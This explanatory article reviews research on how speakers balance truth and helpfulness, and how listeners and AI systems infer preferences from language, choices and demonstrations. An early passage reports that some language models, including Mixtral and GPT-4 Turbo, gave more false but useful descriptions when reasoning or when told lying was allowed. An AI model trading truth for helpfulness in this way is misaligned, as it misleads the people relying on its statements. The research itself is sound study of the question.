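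The model did not explain why participants in the first experiment preferred to talk about good features and mentioned bad ones less often than it predicted. Linglib handles this by penalizing negative descriptions more heavily, on the grounds that they take more effort to process. If guides tend to avoid saying "blue is −2", their silence about blue gives a listener weaker evidence that blue is harmless.

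Liu and colleagues ran the same tasks on language models available in early 2024. In the free-choice task, GPT-4's descriptions were almost always true, and about 90% were helpful. Some weaker models became less honest when asked to write out their reasoning first. For one version of Mixtral, the share of true descriptions fell from 91% to 57%, while the share of helpful ones rose from 72% to 83%. Its fitted λ rose from 0.50 to 0.85.

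When GPT-4 Turbo wrote out its reasoning in the say-it-or-stay-silent task, it was far stricter about truth than people were. Its λ was 0.06 with a neutral prompt. When the prompt told it to make sure tourists got tasty mushrooms and said it was allowed to lie, its λ rose to 0.75, the same as for people without that encouragement.

### What becomes of Grice's maxims

On this account, speakers value both of Grice's maxims, but neither is absolute, and the situation determines how much they conflict. Sumers and colleagues argue that this explains why standards of truthfulness seem to vary. Liu and colleagues recount that people asked for the time often round it to the nearest five minutes, but give the exact minute to someone who is setting a watch. The speaker need not care more about truth in the second case. Rounding 12:03 to 12:05 won't change what someone deciding whether to go to lunch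 does, but it will cause someone setting a watch to set it wrong.

The simple version of the model doesn't fully support this explanation. It scores every falsehood at −1, so at 12:03 "It's 12:05" is penalized as much as "It's midnight". If rounding brings the listener no extra reward, the speaker will round only if the effort saved outweighs this penalty. If "12:05" can instead mean "about 12:05", the answer is true and there is no conflict to explain.

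The 2023 paper also gives a mathematical reason to think that truth and usefulness are closely related, and Linglib's *The Identity Decision Problem* sets out the results. They concern a listener whose only task is to guess the state of the world, earning 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. If the listener guesses each state with the probability it assigns to that state, its expected reward is P(w | u), the probability it gives the true state w after hearing utterance u. The belief speaker's utility is the logarithm of this expected reward, so a speaker who wants to inform and a speaker who wants to help would rank all utterances in the same order. Informing is therefore a special case of helping, in which the listener's problem is to find out what is true.

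Linglib goes further and describes truthfulness as what remains when a speaker averages over every goal the listener could have, but the theorem its code checks under this heading is much weaker. It confirms only that the guessing game scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The broader claim fits the finding that speakers with a wider view lie less. In the mushroom task, however, averaging over all 84 patches doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, because the patches all pose the same sort of problem. "Spotted is +2" beats "spotted is +1" on average because the listener never needs to know how good spots are compared with anything else.

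### Other accounts of relevance

Linguists often define an utterance as relevant if it helps to answer a question under discussion, such as "Which mushroom is best?" Formally, the question divides the possible states of the world into groups, one for each answer, and differences within a group don't matter. Sumers and colleagues prove that any such question can be rewritten as a decision problem in which the listener earns a reward for naming the right group. Not every decision problem can be rewritten as a question, though. If the listener has to guess a number and loses more the further off the guess is, dividing answers into right and wrong leaves out how bad each mistake would be. The 2021 action speaker has the same limitation because it treats its chosen option as the question, and so it gives too little weight to the very bad blue square.

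Wilson and Sperber's relevance theory is a more direct rival. Linglib takes it to predict a λ of 1 and counts the experiments as evidence against it. That conclusion is a little hasty, because relevance theory measures an utterance's relevance by its worthwhile effects on the listener's thinking, set against the effort of processing it, and not by the reward from the listener's next choice. The experiments show that people care about truth in a way the tourist's reward doesn't explain. A defender of relevance theory could reply that true beliefs are among the worthwhile effects, and that the reward in one mushroom patch captures only part of what makes an utterance relevant.

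*Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* drops both truth and reward from the definition. It measures an answer's relevance by how much the answer changes the beliefs of the person who asked the question. Neither the speaker's beliefs nor the facts directly affect the score. This is reasonable, since a listener judging an answer's relevance usually can't check whether it is true. But such a measure can't explain why speakers avoid exaggeration. If the change is measured by how many reward functions the listener rules out, "spotted is +1" and "spotted is +2" are equally relevant, because each rules out 12,500 of the 15,625.

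Other researchers have considered reward but not truth. *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* defines relevance as an utterance's ability to increase the listener's reward, which again corresponds to λ = 1. It mentions earlier work on robot assistants that give people the most helpful observations they can, even if these are somewhat distorted, which would count as exaggeration in the mushroom task.

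People remember who misled them. Most speakers would recognise this as a reason to be honest, but none of these models includes it. *Relevance Is Socially Rewarded, But Not at the Price of Accuracy* (Altay and Mercier, 2020) reports two online experiments, with 801 people, on what earns a source of information a good reputation. Relevance brought social rewards, but not when it made the information less accurate. A tour guide in the mushroom experiments never meets the same tourist twice and never learns how the advice turned out, so exaggerating doesn't put the guide's reputation at risk. The guides may have told the truth out of a habit formed in ordinary conversation, where exaggerating does carry that risk.

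## How can an agent learn from speech that mixes the two?

The mushroom guides had to click a button to choose between instructing and teaching, but in ordinary speech one sentence often does both. A customer who tells a travel agent "I'd like the JetBlue flight" is picking one flight from a list. The customer also hints that they like JetBlue, since they could have called the same flight "the expensive one". An agent that learns from such speech has to work out how much of a sentence is about the present choice and how much is about the speaker's tastes.

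### A flight-booking game

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* by pairing online workers as customer and assistant in a flight-booking task. Flights had eight features, including carrier, price and arrival time. They gave each customer a secret table with a value between −1 and +1 for each feature, and the customer's reward for a flight was the sum of its features weighted by these values, much as in the mushroom task.

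A game had six rounds, each with a new set of three flights. In the first round, the customer typed a message about the flight they wanted. In later rounds, the assistant could guess or ask for another message. A right guess earned 25 points, a wrong guess lost 100, and asking lost 20, so guessing was worthwhile only if the assistant was at least 64% sure. Customers therefore had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds, like a guide whose tourist has several patches to visit. The instructions also encouraged this by telling customers to hope that the assistant would eventually book flights without their help.

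Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from 813 games, about three per game. Assuming every game ran its full length, the human assistants guessed right without a message in about 57% of the later rounds.

Some messages only identified a flight, such as "i like the flight that is $64". Others expressed general preferences, such as "anything but american". Many fell in between. "One stop that is short" identifies the flight to book now and also suggests that the customer dislikes long stopovers, though it leaves out most of the table.

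### Two reasons to say the same thing

The model is a pragmatic listener that asks which reward function would have led the customer to write this message. Its speaker has two possible reasons for choosing words:

S(u | w, s) = α · S_action(u | w, s) + (1 − α) · S_reward(u | w),

where u is the message, w the customer's table of values and s the set of flights on offer. The number α says how "nearsighted" the speaker is. At α = 1 the speaker cares only about getting the right flight now, and at α = 0 only about describing their preferences.

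The action term has two steps. The customer picks the flight that is best according to w, then chooses words that would lead a listener to that flight:

S_action(u | w, s) = Σ P(u | a, s) · P(a | w, s),

where the sum runs over the three flights. The model allows for customers who sometimes ask for a worse flight, but real customers rarely did, so the researchers set P(a | w, s) to 1 for the best flight and 0 for the others. For P(u | a, s), they trained a neural network to work out which flight a message refers to. The more confidently the network picks flight a after reading a message, the likelier the model considers that message as a way of asking for a.

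The reward term ignores the flights on offer. A second network scores how well a message fits a table of preferences, and the model turns the scores into probabilities by comparing the message with a stock of short messages from the training data. Many messages reveal little about preferences, so the researchers trained this network together with one that describes flights, and let each message count mainly towards whichever network explained it better.

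Suppose one flight is an expensive JetBlue flight and the others are cheap flights with other carriers. The listener thinks the customer is equally likely to be someone who likes JetBlue or someone who likes expensive flights. Both would choose the same flight, and both could call it "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight". The action term gives each phrase a probability of 50% for either customer, so on its own it wouldn't change the listener's beliefs. Suppose also that someone describing their tastes would mention JetBlue 90% of the time if they liked JetBlue and 10% of the time if they liked expensive flights. With α at 0.5, a customer who likes JetBlue says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.70, and one who likes expensive flights says it with probability 0.30. A listener who hears the phrase is therefore 70% sure that the customer likes JetBlue. If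 the listener ignored the action term, that figure would be 90%.

The choice of flight also gives evidence about the customer's view of price, which the phrase leaves out. This customer accepted a high price, so a strong preference for cheap flights is now less likely. A mild one is still possible, because flying JetBlue may have mattered more.

### How well it works

Lin and colleagues tested the listeners on messages from 91 games. After each message, they drew 1,000 new sets of three flights and checked how often the listener's estimate of the customer's preferences picked out the customer's favourite.

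| What the listener uses | Accuracy on new sets |
|---|---|
| **Actions only (α = 1)** | 52.8% |
| **Reward language only (α = 0)** | 57.8% |
| **Both (α = 0.5)** | 59.1% |
| **Whichever is better in each round** | 62.9% |

The listener that used both sources scored 59.1%, significantly better than the other two, while guessing would give 33%. Most of its lead over the action-only listener came from the reward language. A listener that knew three of the eight values exactly and nothing about the rest would score about 59% too.

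Modelling the speaker also improved accuracy. When networks inferred likely preferences directly from a message, without modelling what else the customer might have written, accuracy fell to 53.6% with one version and 52.7% with another. Modelling the customer's choice of words therefore improved accuracy about as much as adding reward language to an action-only listener.

The test games may overstate how much customers' messages usually reveal about their preferences. The researchers chose the 91 highest-scoring games because they thought these pairs had communicated best. But a pair could score highly only if the assistant guessed right in later rounds without asking, which is easier when the customer's early messages reveal more. A random sample of games would probably contain more messages that only identify a flight.

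### Why words help early and choices help later

Having both sources helped most, compared with having only actions, after the first few messages. Its advantage over having only reward language grew as messages accumulated. Lin and colleagues explain that customers tend to name the features they feel most strongly about, so the first message may reveal the most important part of the table. A single choice of flight reveals much less about the table, because many tables would lead to the same choice.

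Later messages often repeat earlier ones. Suppose a customer writes "jetblue" in the first round and "jetblue one" in the second, when the JetBlue flight costs more and has two stops. The second message adds little, but the choice of flight shows that JetBlue matters more to this customer than price and stops together, even though neither message mentioned price or stops. Each new set of flights presents a different trade-off, and the choice gives some information about all eight features.

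An agent still learns slowly from choices. Five possible values for each of eight features give 390,625 possible tables. Six choices among three flights have at most 729 outcomes, so even the most informative choices would leave more than 500 tables that fit them, on average.

The model may also overstate the problem with repeated words. It treats messages as independent given the customer's preferences, so it counts "jetblue" written five times as five separate pieces of evidence, even though the customer may just be repeating a phrase that worked. A listener that relies on words alone is likely to become too confident about JetBlue and stay ignorant about the customer's other preferences.

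The evidence for the later advantage of actions is fairly thin. The lead over the reward-only listener became statistically significant only after five or more messages, and the test set had fewer than 25 cases with five messages and fewer than 25 with six. These games are also unusual, because a customer writes a fifth message only if the assistant has kept asking or guessing wrong, which suggests the earlier messages were not very informative.

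The action evidence, however, was worse than it needed to be, because the network that identified which flight a message referred to was right only 74% of the time. About a quarter of the choices the listener learned from were therefore mistaken. When the researchers skipped the rounds with mistakes, the listener's lead over the reward-only listener after six messages rose from two percentage points to six. They point out that a booking site could get the same benefit by letting customers click on the flight they want.

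### A fixed weight or an inferred horizon?

The researchers kept α at 0.5 for every message, while the latent-horizon listener in the mushroom task infers from the utterance how far ahead the speaker was looking. But for a single message, a listener who is unsure about α draws the same conclusions about the customer as one who fixes α at its average value. This is because the formula is a weighted sum, so averaging over the possible values of α gives the same formula with the average α in it.

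Inferring α could help when a customer sends several messages, because a listener with a fixed α can't learn how that customer tends to speak. If the first three messages only point at flights, the fourth probably will too, and the listener should be wary of inferring a general preference from it.

A bigger difference between the two models is how they combine the present and the future. Lin and colleagues average two probabilities, as if the speaker tossed a coin before each message and then pursued only one aim. Sumers and colleagues' mushroom speaker averages two rewards and then chooses words that do well on the average. These methods produce very different speech in the patch with a spotted red, a solid red and a striped blue mushroom. The table compares the mushroom speaker at a horizon of two with a speaker who tosses a coin to decide whether to care only about the present patch or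 only about later ones. Both speakers can say only the three utterances shown.

| | Coin toss (α = 0.5) | Horizon of two |
|---|---|---|
| **"Take the spotted red one"** | 50% | 26% |
| **"Blue is −2"** | 2% | 73% |
| **"Green is +2"** | 48% | 1% |

The warning about blue is the best compromise because it is second best for both aims, but the coin-tossing speaker hardly ever gives it. Messages like "one stop that is short" look like compromises, so the mushroom speaker seems closer to how people talk in this respect. The flight model can partly make up for this, because its reward network learned from real messages and will have picked up some compromises from them. The flight model is also much easier to apply to free text, because with the mushroom model the listener would have to calculate the future reward of every sentence the customer might have typed.

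Free text also makes the speaker's horizon harder to recognise. In the mushroom task, the listener could easily tell an instruction from a description. Lin and colleagues ranked messages by which source of evidence had helped more. Reward language helped most with a long message that began "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" Actions helped most with "the cheaper the better", and did well with "like american airlines best". Both are grammatically general statements about value, but they favoured the action-only listener because each mentions a single feature, while the choice of flight gives evidence about the other seven. The messages the researchers call farsighted are therefore those that convey a lot, and a listener who judged the horizon by grammar would often be wrong.

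The 62.9% in the results table is the score of an imaginary listener that checks, for each round, whether actions alone or reward language alone gives the better estimate, and uses that one. It beats the equal mixture by 3.8 points, which is a rough limit on what a listener could gain by choosing better between the two estimates. A real listener would have to choose based on the words, without seeing the answers. Some of the 3.8 points must also come from rounds in which one estimate happened to be closer for reasons that nobody could have inferred from the message.

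### Praise, commands and descriptions

Another approach is to decide what kind of message it is before learning anything from it. Sumers and colleagues did this with the messages from their chat game, in which a teacher advised a partner who was steering a robot. They sorted the messages into three forms, each of which is about something different:

- **Evaluative feedback**, such as "Keep it up excellent", is about what the learner has just done.
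- **Imperative feedback**, such as "Top left would have been better", is about something the learner could have done.
- **Descriptive feedback**, such as "I think Yellow is bad", is about features of the objects.

Imperative feedback is similar to an instruction in the mushroom task, except that it comes after the event. Praise, the most common form of feedback in the chat game, has no counterpart in the mushroom task.

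In each round, the learner had eight seconds to collect objects from one of four corners, each holding five objects. An object's colour showed whether it was good or bad, and its shape showed how good or bad it was. To learn the values from chat, the artificial learner first splits each message at the punctuation and sorts the pieces into the three forms. A standard program then scores how positive or negative each piece is, on a scale the researchers stretched to run from −30 to +30. The learner treats this score as a noisy report of the value of whatever the message is about:

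sentiment = f · w + noise,

where w lists the value of each kind of object and f lists each kind's share in the behaviour, corner or description in question. This is a linear regression, with the sentiment as the outcome and the values as the unknowns.

In the researchers' settings, the learner starts by expecting every kind of object to be worth 0, with a variance of 25, and gives the noise a variance of 0.5. "The light-blue squares are high valued" has a sentiment of +13 and concerns one kind of object, so the estimate for light-blue squares rises from 0 to 12.7. Suppose the learner has just collected two pink squares, two pink circles and a yellow square, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which scores +17. The estimates for pink squares and pink circles each rise to 17.9, and the estimate for yellow squares rises to 8.9. If yellow squares are bad, that last estimate is wrong,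 and only later messages can correct it.

The researchers built three learners. The "literal" one works as just described. The "pragmatic" one adds two rules of thumb. If a message has no clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", it treats the message as positive. It also lowers its estimate of the value of every kind of object the message doesn't mention, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters. The third learner is a small neural network trained on messages from the human pairs, with no labels for the three forms. It still learned much of the distinction, linking words like "pink" directly to values, while the effect of praise depended on what the learner had just collected. It handled negative descriptions badly, probably because teachers had rarely written them.

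### Nearly as good as people

The researchers then recruited 148 more people to teach one of the three learners live. They also replayed the earlier messages between human pairs to the same learners. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal** | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| **Neural network** | 25.3 | 35.0 |
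| **Pragmatic** | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| **Human** | | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner did significantly better than the literal one and came within 1.5 points of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. Learners improved faster over the rounds with a live teacher than with replayed messages. A live teacher responds to what the learner has just done, whereas a replayed "good job" refers to somebody else's behaviour.

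Sumers and colleagues trained the learners on messages drawn at random from the whole collection, then tested them on 100 new arrangements of objects to see which form of feedback generalized best. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2 with only descriptions, 50.4 with only evaluations and 31.7 with only imperatives. With all three forms together it scored 52.5, less than with descriptions alone.

This result is weaker support than it looks for the idea that descriptions carry over and instructions don't, because the comparison depends heavily on how the learner interpreted the imperatives. It looked for the name of a corner and credited everything there equally. If the top left corner holds five different kinds of object, "Top left would have been better" raises the estimate for all five to 15.5, including any that the teacher would have told the learner to leave behind. A human listener would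 assume that the corner was better because of its best objects. With descriptions, the learner didn't have to guess which objects were meant, because teachers named colours and shapes in predictable words.

The pragmatic learner's second rule widens the gap. After "pink squares are good", it marks down everything else, which is often correct because teachers tend to name the best objects. After "top left", it marks down whatever is missing from that corner, although the teacher may have left those objects out simply because they weren't there. The literal learner, which doesn't have this rule, scored 40.6 on descriptions, so the two rules together account for 17.6 of the pragmatic learner's 58.2 points.

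Imperatives were also rare, appearing in only 6% of the 1,040 rounds, or about 62. The classifier that identified them made mistakes, which matter more for a rare form than for a common one. Teachers also chose when to use each form, so the messages differ in other ways too.

In the mushroom experiment, pragmatic inference greatly improved the results for instructions and slightly worsened those for descriptions. In the chat game, the pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions. These results don't conflict, because "pragmatic" means something different in each study. The mushroom listener considered why the guide would name one mushroom rather than the others in view. The chat learner never compared the top left corner with the other three, so it missed the information that makes an instruction useful in other situations.

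### Language models on the same problems

Both studies date from before large language models could reliably interpret messages like these, so their researchers had to train small networks on a few thousand messages or write lists of synonyms for "pink". Later work has replaced several of those parts. In *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), a pretrained language model estimates how likely a person with given beliefs would be to offer a piece of advice. An agent treats the advice as evidence, as the flight listener does, and combines it with its own experience. Across ten video games, advice helped both people and agents avoid risky moves and make key discoveries sooner. The agents were learning how each game worked, which is more than learning what the speaker valued.

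Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, replaced the sentiment score. They point out that a single score can't represent a comment like "the start is good, but the end is bad." A comment like "To the left of the lamp is good" may praise a step the agent took or suggest one it should take, so in their method a language model first decides whether a comment is an evaluation or a correction. It then assigns rewards to particular places on a grid. In an experiment with 26 people, this method beat a sentiment-based learner, provided the participants had guidance on how to phrase their comments. The comparison isn't quite a re-test of the chat game, because the sentiment-based learner spread one score over everything the agent had done. Sumers and colleagues treated praise that way, but handled commands and descriptions separately.

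*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct successor to the flight game. It simplifies the game to four features and removes the customer's messages. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights, then sees which one a simulated customer wanted. This tests only the action half of Lin and colleagues' problem, and with much better evidence, since the model sees each choice directly. It also has only 624 possible customers instead of 390,625. After five rounds, an ideal listener using Bayes' rule reached 81% accuracy on new sets of flights. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51%, human participants 47%, and Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, 37%, which is barely better than guessing.

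The researchers then trained small models to imitate the ideal listener, including its mistaken early guesses. For comparison, they trained other copies on the customer's true choices. They also measured what the models believed, by asking them to rate the customer's preferences and calculating which flight those ratings implied. The results for Gemma 2 9B were as follows:

| | Model picks the flight | Flight calculated from the model's ratings |
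|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 37% | 48% |
| **Original, told the customer's preferences** | 38% | 62% |
| **Trained on true choices** | 61% | 64% |
| **Trained on the ideal listener** | 76% | 72% |

The second row shows what happened when the researchers gave the model a description, in this case a written summary of everything the ideal listener had inferred about the customer. The model's ratings became more accurate, but its own picks hardly changed. The mushroom models assume that a listener who learns what green is worth will use that knowledge to choose, and this model mostly didn't. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a better way of writing the summary might have worked. Their result also comes from one small model and doesn't show how models trained to reason in words would do.

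How much a description helps depends partly on the model used. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) used a different set of tasks, including choosing flights, to compare prompts with and without a sentence stating what the user wanted. With one method of choosing, the sentence helped a LLaMA model on all four datasets. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model built for efficiency, the difference was mostly too small to distinguish from chance, though it was among the clearest on one of the flight tasks.

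Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal activity of Qiu and colleagues' trained models to find where information about a customer fails to shape the recommendation. The version of Gemma trained on the ideal listener made the same recommendation as that listener 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on true choices. Simple classifiers could recover estimates of the customer's preferences from the internal activity of both versions, though more accurately from the first. The version trained on true choices held more information about the customer than its recommendations reflected. Its recommendations improved when the researchers copied the other version's internal estimates into it, but they still didn't match the other version's. Training on the ideal listener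 had therefore improved both the model's estimates and its use of them.

Qiu and colleagues also replaced the simulated customers with 500 people, who rated their own preferences before choosing flights. Every trained model and the ideal listener did worse with these people than with simulated customers, largely because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had just stated. The untrained models did surprisingly well from the first round but didn't improve over later ones. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes such models as falling back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight, which is often a good guess with real customers. In Lin and colleagues' mixture, a customer's words and choices are both assumed to come from one table of values. That was true of their customers, who had been given the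 table, but real customers' words and choices will sometimes conflict, and the listener will have to decide which to believe.

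## Where do descriptions fail to carry over?

"Green is +2" carries over to new patches only if the speaker and listener mean the same thing by "green", as the mushroom model assumes. If the listener can't tell red from green, it will take red and green mushrooms equally readily, and the description's future utility will fall from 1.28 to 0.96. If the listener applies the word "green" to mushrooms the speaker calls blue, the future utility drops to −1.28. If a literal listener with this second confusion were told to "take the spotted green one", it would take spotted blue ones, for a future utility of −0.25. Descriptions affect choices in more patches than instructions do, so a misunderstood description can also do more harm.

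### When the teacher can't see what the learner sees

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested how much teaching depends on the teacher and learner seeing the same things. They used much the same game as the chat experiment, but changed the objects' values. The learner steers a robot to one of four corners to collect objects. Circles earned points, triangles were worth nothing and squares lost points, while colour showed the size of the gain or loss. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. Some teachers saw the objects' values as well as the shapes and colours on the learner's screen. Others saw where each object was and what it was worth, but not its shape or colour.

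The 164 pairs who finished had these average scores, out of a possible 186:

| | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values and positions |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | 100 | 59 |
| **Demonstration** | 98 | 105 |

Learners who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chat from teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours added nothing to what learners could work out from their own scores. Demonstrations worked about as well whether or not teachers could see the shapes and colours.

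The messages suggest why. Excluding very common words, about a quarter of the words from teachers with the full view named shapes or colours, compared with about 2% from teachers without it. Teachers without the full view instead referred to positions and to the learner's last moves, as in "top left corner is the best". That was true only of the round just finished, because the next round had a new arrangement. A learner could still think back to what was in that corner and work out why it was good, but a demonstration gives more information because it shows which of 124 possible sets of objects the teacher would collect. Chat failed here because teachers could no longer describe features, not because learners ignored or misread their descriptions.

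Demonstrations and instructions both indicate an act and leave the listener to infer the reason for it, and in the mushroom model they can carry the same information. But the instruction "take the spotted red one" depends on the speaker and listener having the same idea of spots and red, while picking up the mushroom doesn't. So the robustness of demonstrations in this game isn't evidence that spoken instructions would be equally robust.

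Demonstrations can also mislead when the demonstrator misunderstands the task. This game didn't test that, because the teachers knew every object's value and position and could play well without seeing the shapes. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) simulated someone who prefers a pink goal but doesn't realise that some blocks in a maze have gaps to walk through. In two of three mazes, this person can find a way only to the yellow goal. A program that assumed the person understood the maze concluded, confidently and wrongly, that they preferred yellow. A program that inferred the person's understanding and preference together identified the preference correctly. The 100 people who watched the same routes also took the walker's understanding into account.

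### Why language did better with harder rules

When teacher and learner do share a vocabulary, language has an advantage that the 2020 scores hardly show. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied how complicated the lesson was. In their first experiment, 416 people played in pairs. Objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, making eight kinds, each worth +1 or −1. Every teacher could see the features and the values. After ten rounds of chat or demonstrations, the learner had to say what each kind was worth.

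The researchers used rules with complexities of 1, 4 and 6 on an established scale. Their regression results imply the following advantage for language:

| Example of a rule | Complexity | Odds of a correct answer with language, relative to demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue ones are good** | 1 | 1.2 times |
| **Solid pink ones and hollow blue ones are good** | 4 | 2.3 times |
| **Solid triangles and hollow blue ones are good** | 6 | 3.6 times |

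Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, although the statistical evidence for this was weak (p = .045). How much accuracy they lose by simplifying depends on the rule. For the third rule in the table, a learner who decides that triangles are good is right about six of the eight kinds. For the second, a learner who relies on any single feature is right about only four, no better than guessing.

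A second experiment, with 568 people and only the two easier levels of complexity, tested the researchers' explanation that language succeeds by naming features directly. They again hid the features from some teachers, which made language much less effective but had no such effect on demonstrations. Even with the simplest rules, learners whose teachers chatted without seeing the features scored lower than those who watched demonstrations. These teachers wrote more than those who could see the features, but their learners learned less. One of them listed the value of every object in every round, so the information could be put into words, but few people would make that effort.

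With the harder rules, teachers and learners who used chat both rated the game easy when both could see the features and hard when they couldn't. With demonstrations, teachers rated it easy but learners rated it hard. Three quarters of the demonstrations simply earned the highest possible score for the round, so the learner had to work out the rule behind them.

English speakers already know words like "hollow" when they start such a game, but the neural networks that Yu and colleagues trained had to invent their own signals. Students taught with language still did better, except in the simplest world, which had three colours and three shapes. In that world, students taught either way did about equally well on the reward tables used in training, so the difference came from new tables. Only 36 tables are possible there, and the networks trained on about 29 of them, which may have been too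 little practice for them to invent a language that worked for new tables.

Scarce practice can't be the whole explanation, though. With four colours and four shapes there are 576 tables, and the researchers also trained students on only 5% of them, again about 29. The students taught by demonstration did no better than chance, while those taught through language still did clearly better than chance. The language teachers used only two messages in total, so a message can't have stood for one particular table and probably indicated which features tended to be better than others. Yu and colleagues predict that people without an established vocabulary would also learn simple tasks better from demonstrations, but they did not test this on people.

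### When the value of a feature depends on the others

The harder rules in the 2023 experiment also violate the mushroom model's assumption that an object's value is the sum of its feature values. Suppose that solid pink and hollow blue objects are worth +1 each, and that hollow pink and solid blue objects are worth −1 each. If values were sums, the two pairs would have equal totals, because each pair contains one pink, one blue, one solid and one hollow. But the first pair totals +2 and the second −2, so no table of separate feature values can describe this rule. Any statement about a single feature, such as "pink is good", is wrong half the time.

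People coped because chat let them combine features. A speaker in the mushroom model could do the same if the menu included descriptions such as "spotted green ones are worth +3". But a literal listener who heard that would take the spotted green mushroom if it was there and otherwise guess, just as if told to take it. The future utility would be 0.75, the same as for the instruction. A description that mentions both colour and texture covers only one kind of mushroom in nine, so it applies no more widely than the instruction.

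The 2020 game fell between these extremes. Circles were good in general, but pink helped only on some shapes, since pink triangles were worth nothing. (For half of the players, yellow replaced pink.) Sumers and colleagues used the learners' later choices to estimate how much weight the learners gave to each feature and combination. Only those taught through chat by teachers with the full view gave enough weight to pink circles. Learners who watched demonstrations gave more weight to circles of any colour. Many chat teachers had named the best objects straight away and only much later, if at all, mentioned that triangles were worthless.

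To make these estimates, the researchers treated each combination of colour and shape as a separate feature. This gave 19 features (four colours, three shapes and 12 combinations), whose values could be added up as before. The same method would let a listener in the mushroom task learn about spotted green mushrooms separately. But it gives the listener many more values to learn, so the researchers also assumed that people rely on only a few features at a time. A listener would need some assumption like this to learn much from one sentence.

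### When the listener has to plan

A forager who knows which mushroom is best only has to pick it, but in most tasks it takes several steps to reach the valuable thing. If a blue gem is behind a locked red door, a listener who hears "the blue gem is the valuable one" still has to work out that they need a red key. Listeners who know how doors and keys work can do this, but those who don't can make little use of the description. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' maps, messages that gave only the treasure's location got much lower ratings than messages with directions.

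Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with several steps will need a model of planning. They also suggest adding sentences that describe how the world works, such as "red keys open red doors". People give a lot of this information when they can write freely. In the video-game experiments by Colas and colleagues, players explained something about how the game worked in 88% of their messages, how to win in 64%, and how to lose in 74%.

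Their artificial player could use such advice because it had a planner. It kept 20 candidate sets of rules and used the most likely one to simulate its next ten moves. Advice cut the median number of attempts it needed from 2.5 to 1.25, and the median for people from 4 to 2.25. LLaMA-3.1-70B, a 2024 language model that played without the planner or the candidate rules, did not do significantly better with advice than without it. A stronger model might well be able to plan without a separate planner.

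Even with a planner, people gained little from advice in games that depended on quick reactions, where knowing what to do is only part of the skill. Errors also remained a problem, appearing in 11% of the messages. In one game, a person and an artificial player who had been wrongly warned about harmless green blocks avoided them completely for the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times. This left the two players no chance to discover the mistake.

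*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that assumes the speaker has a plan for both of them and mentions only part of it. In one example, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer how many. It works out a joint plan for each possible goal and estimates how well that plan fits what the person has said and done. It inferred goals more accurately than a system that took instructions literally and one that only watched the person's actions. But it chose from a short list of goals for the task at hand, such as which of four gems the person wanted, and did not learn what the person would value in a different task.

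### Wishes about order and manner

Some wishes cannot be turned into an ordinary reward function, however well the listener plans. An ordinary, or "Markov", reward function scores each act by the current situation, regardless of what happened earlier, as the table of mushroom values does. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are tasks no such function can express.

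For example, suppose two patches each offer a red and a green mushroom, and the speaker wants one of each colour. Green then red should score as highly as red then green, and both should beat two of the same colour. But if the two mixed baskets are equally good and nothing beats them, red and green must be worth the same within each patch, so two reds will score just as highly as a mixed basket. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in a summary for the AI laboratory DeepMind, give the example of a robot that should go all the way around a room in either direction, where whether a step is right depends on which way the robot was already going.

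When Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in very small worlds, nearly every setting they tried included some tasks that no Markov reward could express. The share of these tasks rose as the acceptable ways of behaving became less alike. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having any single function that works in all of them. A speaker could then give an accurate description for each environment and still have no description that covers them all. The researchers provide an efficient method for finding a reward function that works across a given set of environments, if there is one.

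Sumers and colleagues cite this work and suggest that instructions may be best for such preferences. In their model, however, each instruction names a single mushroom, so a speaker can't use one to request a mixed basket either. The speaker would need a longer instruction, such as "take one of each colour".

The other solution is to give the reward function a memory. If the listener keeps track of what is in the basket, "a colour you don't have yet is worth 1" is an ordinary description, and it works in any patch. Abel, Barreto and colleagues took this approach in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022). According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), they showed that adding information to the agent's picture of its situation can handle tasks like the mixed basket. Bowling and colleagues also show that if a person's preferences between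 whole sequences of events meet the standard conditions for rational choice, some reward function always fits them, as long as it can depend on the whole history. Each step's reward is how much that step improves the sequence so far.

The listener's difficulty is knowing what to remember. For the mixed basket, the listener needs to remember only which of three colours it already has, so there are eight possibilities. A listener who remembered every pick would face about 3.5 billion possible sequences after ten picks from nine kinds of mushroom, too many to learn a separate value for each. The phrase "a colour you don't have yet" helps by identifying which part of the history matters.

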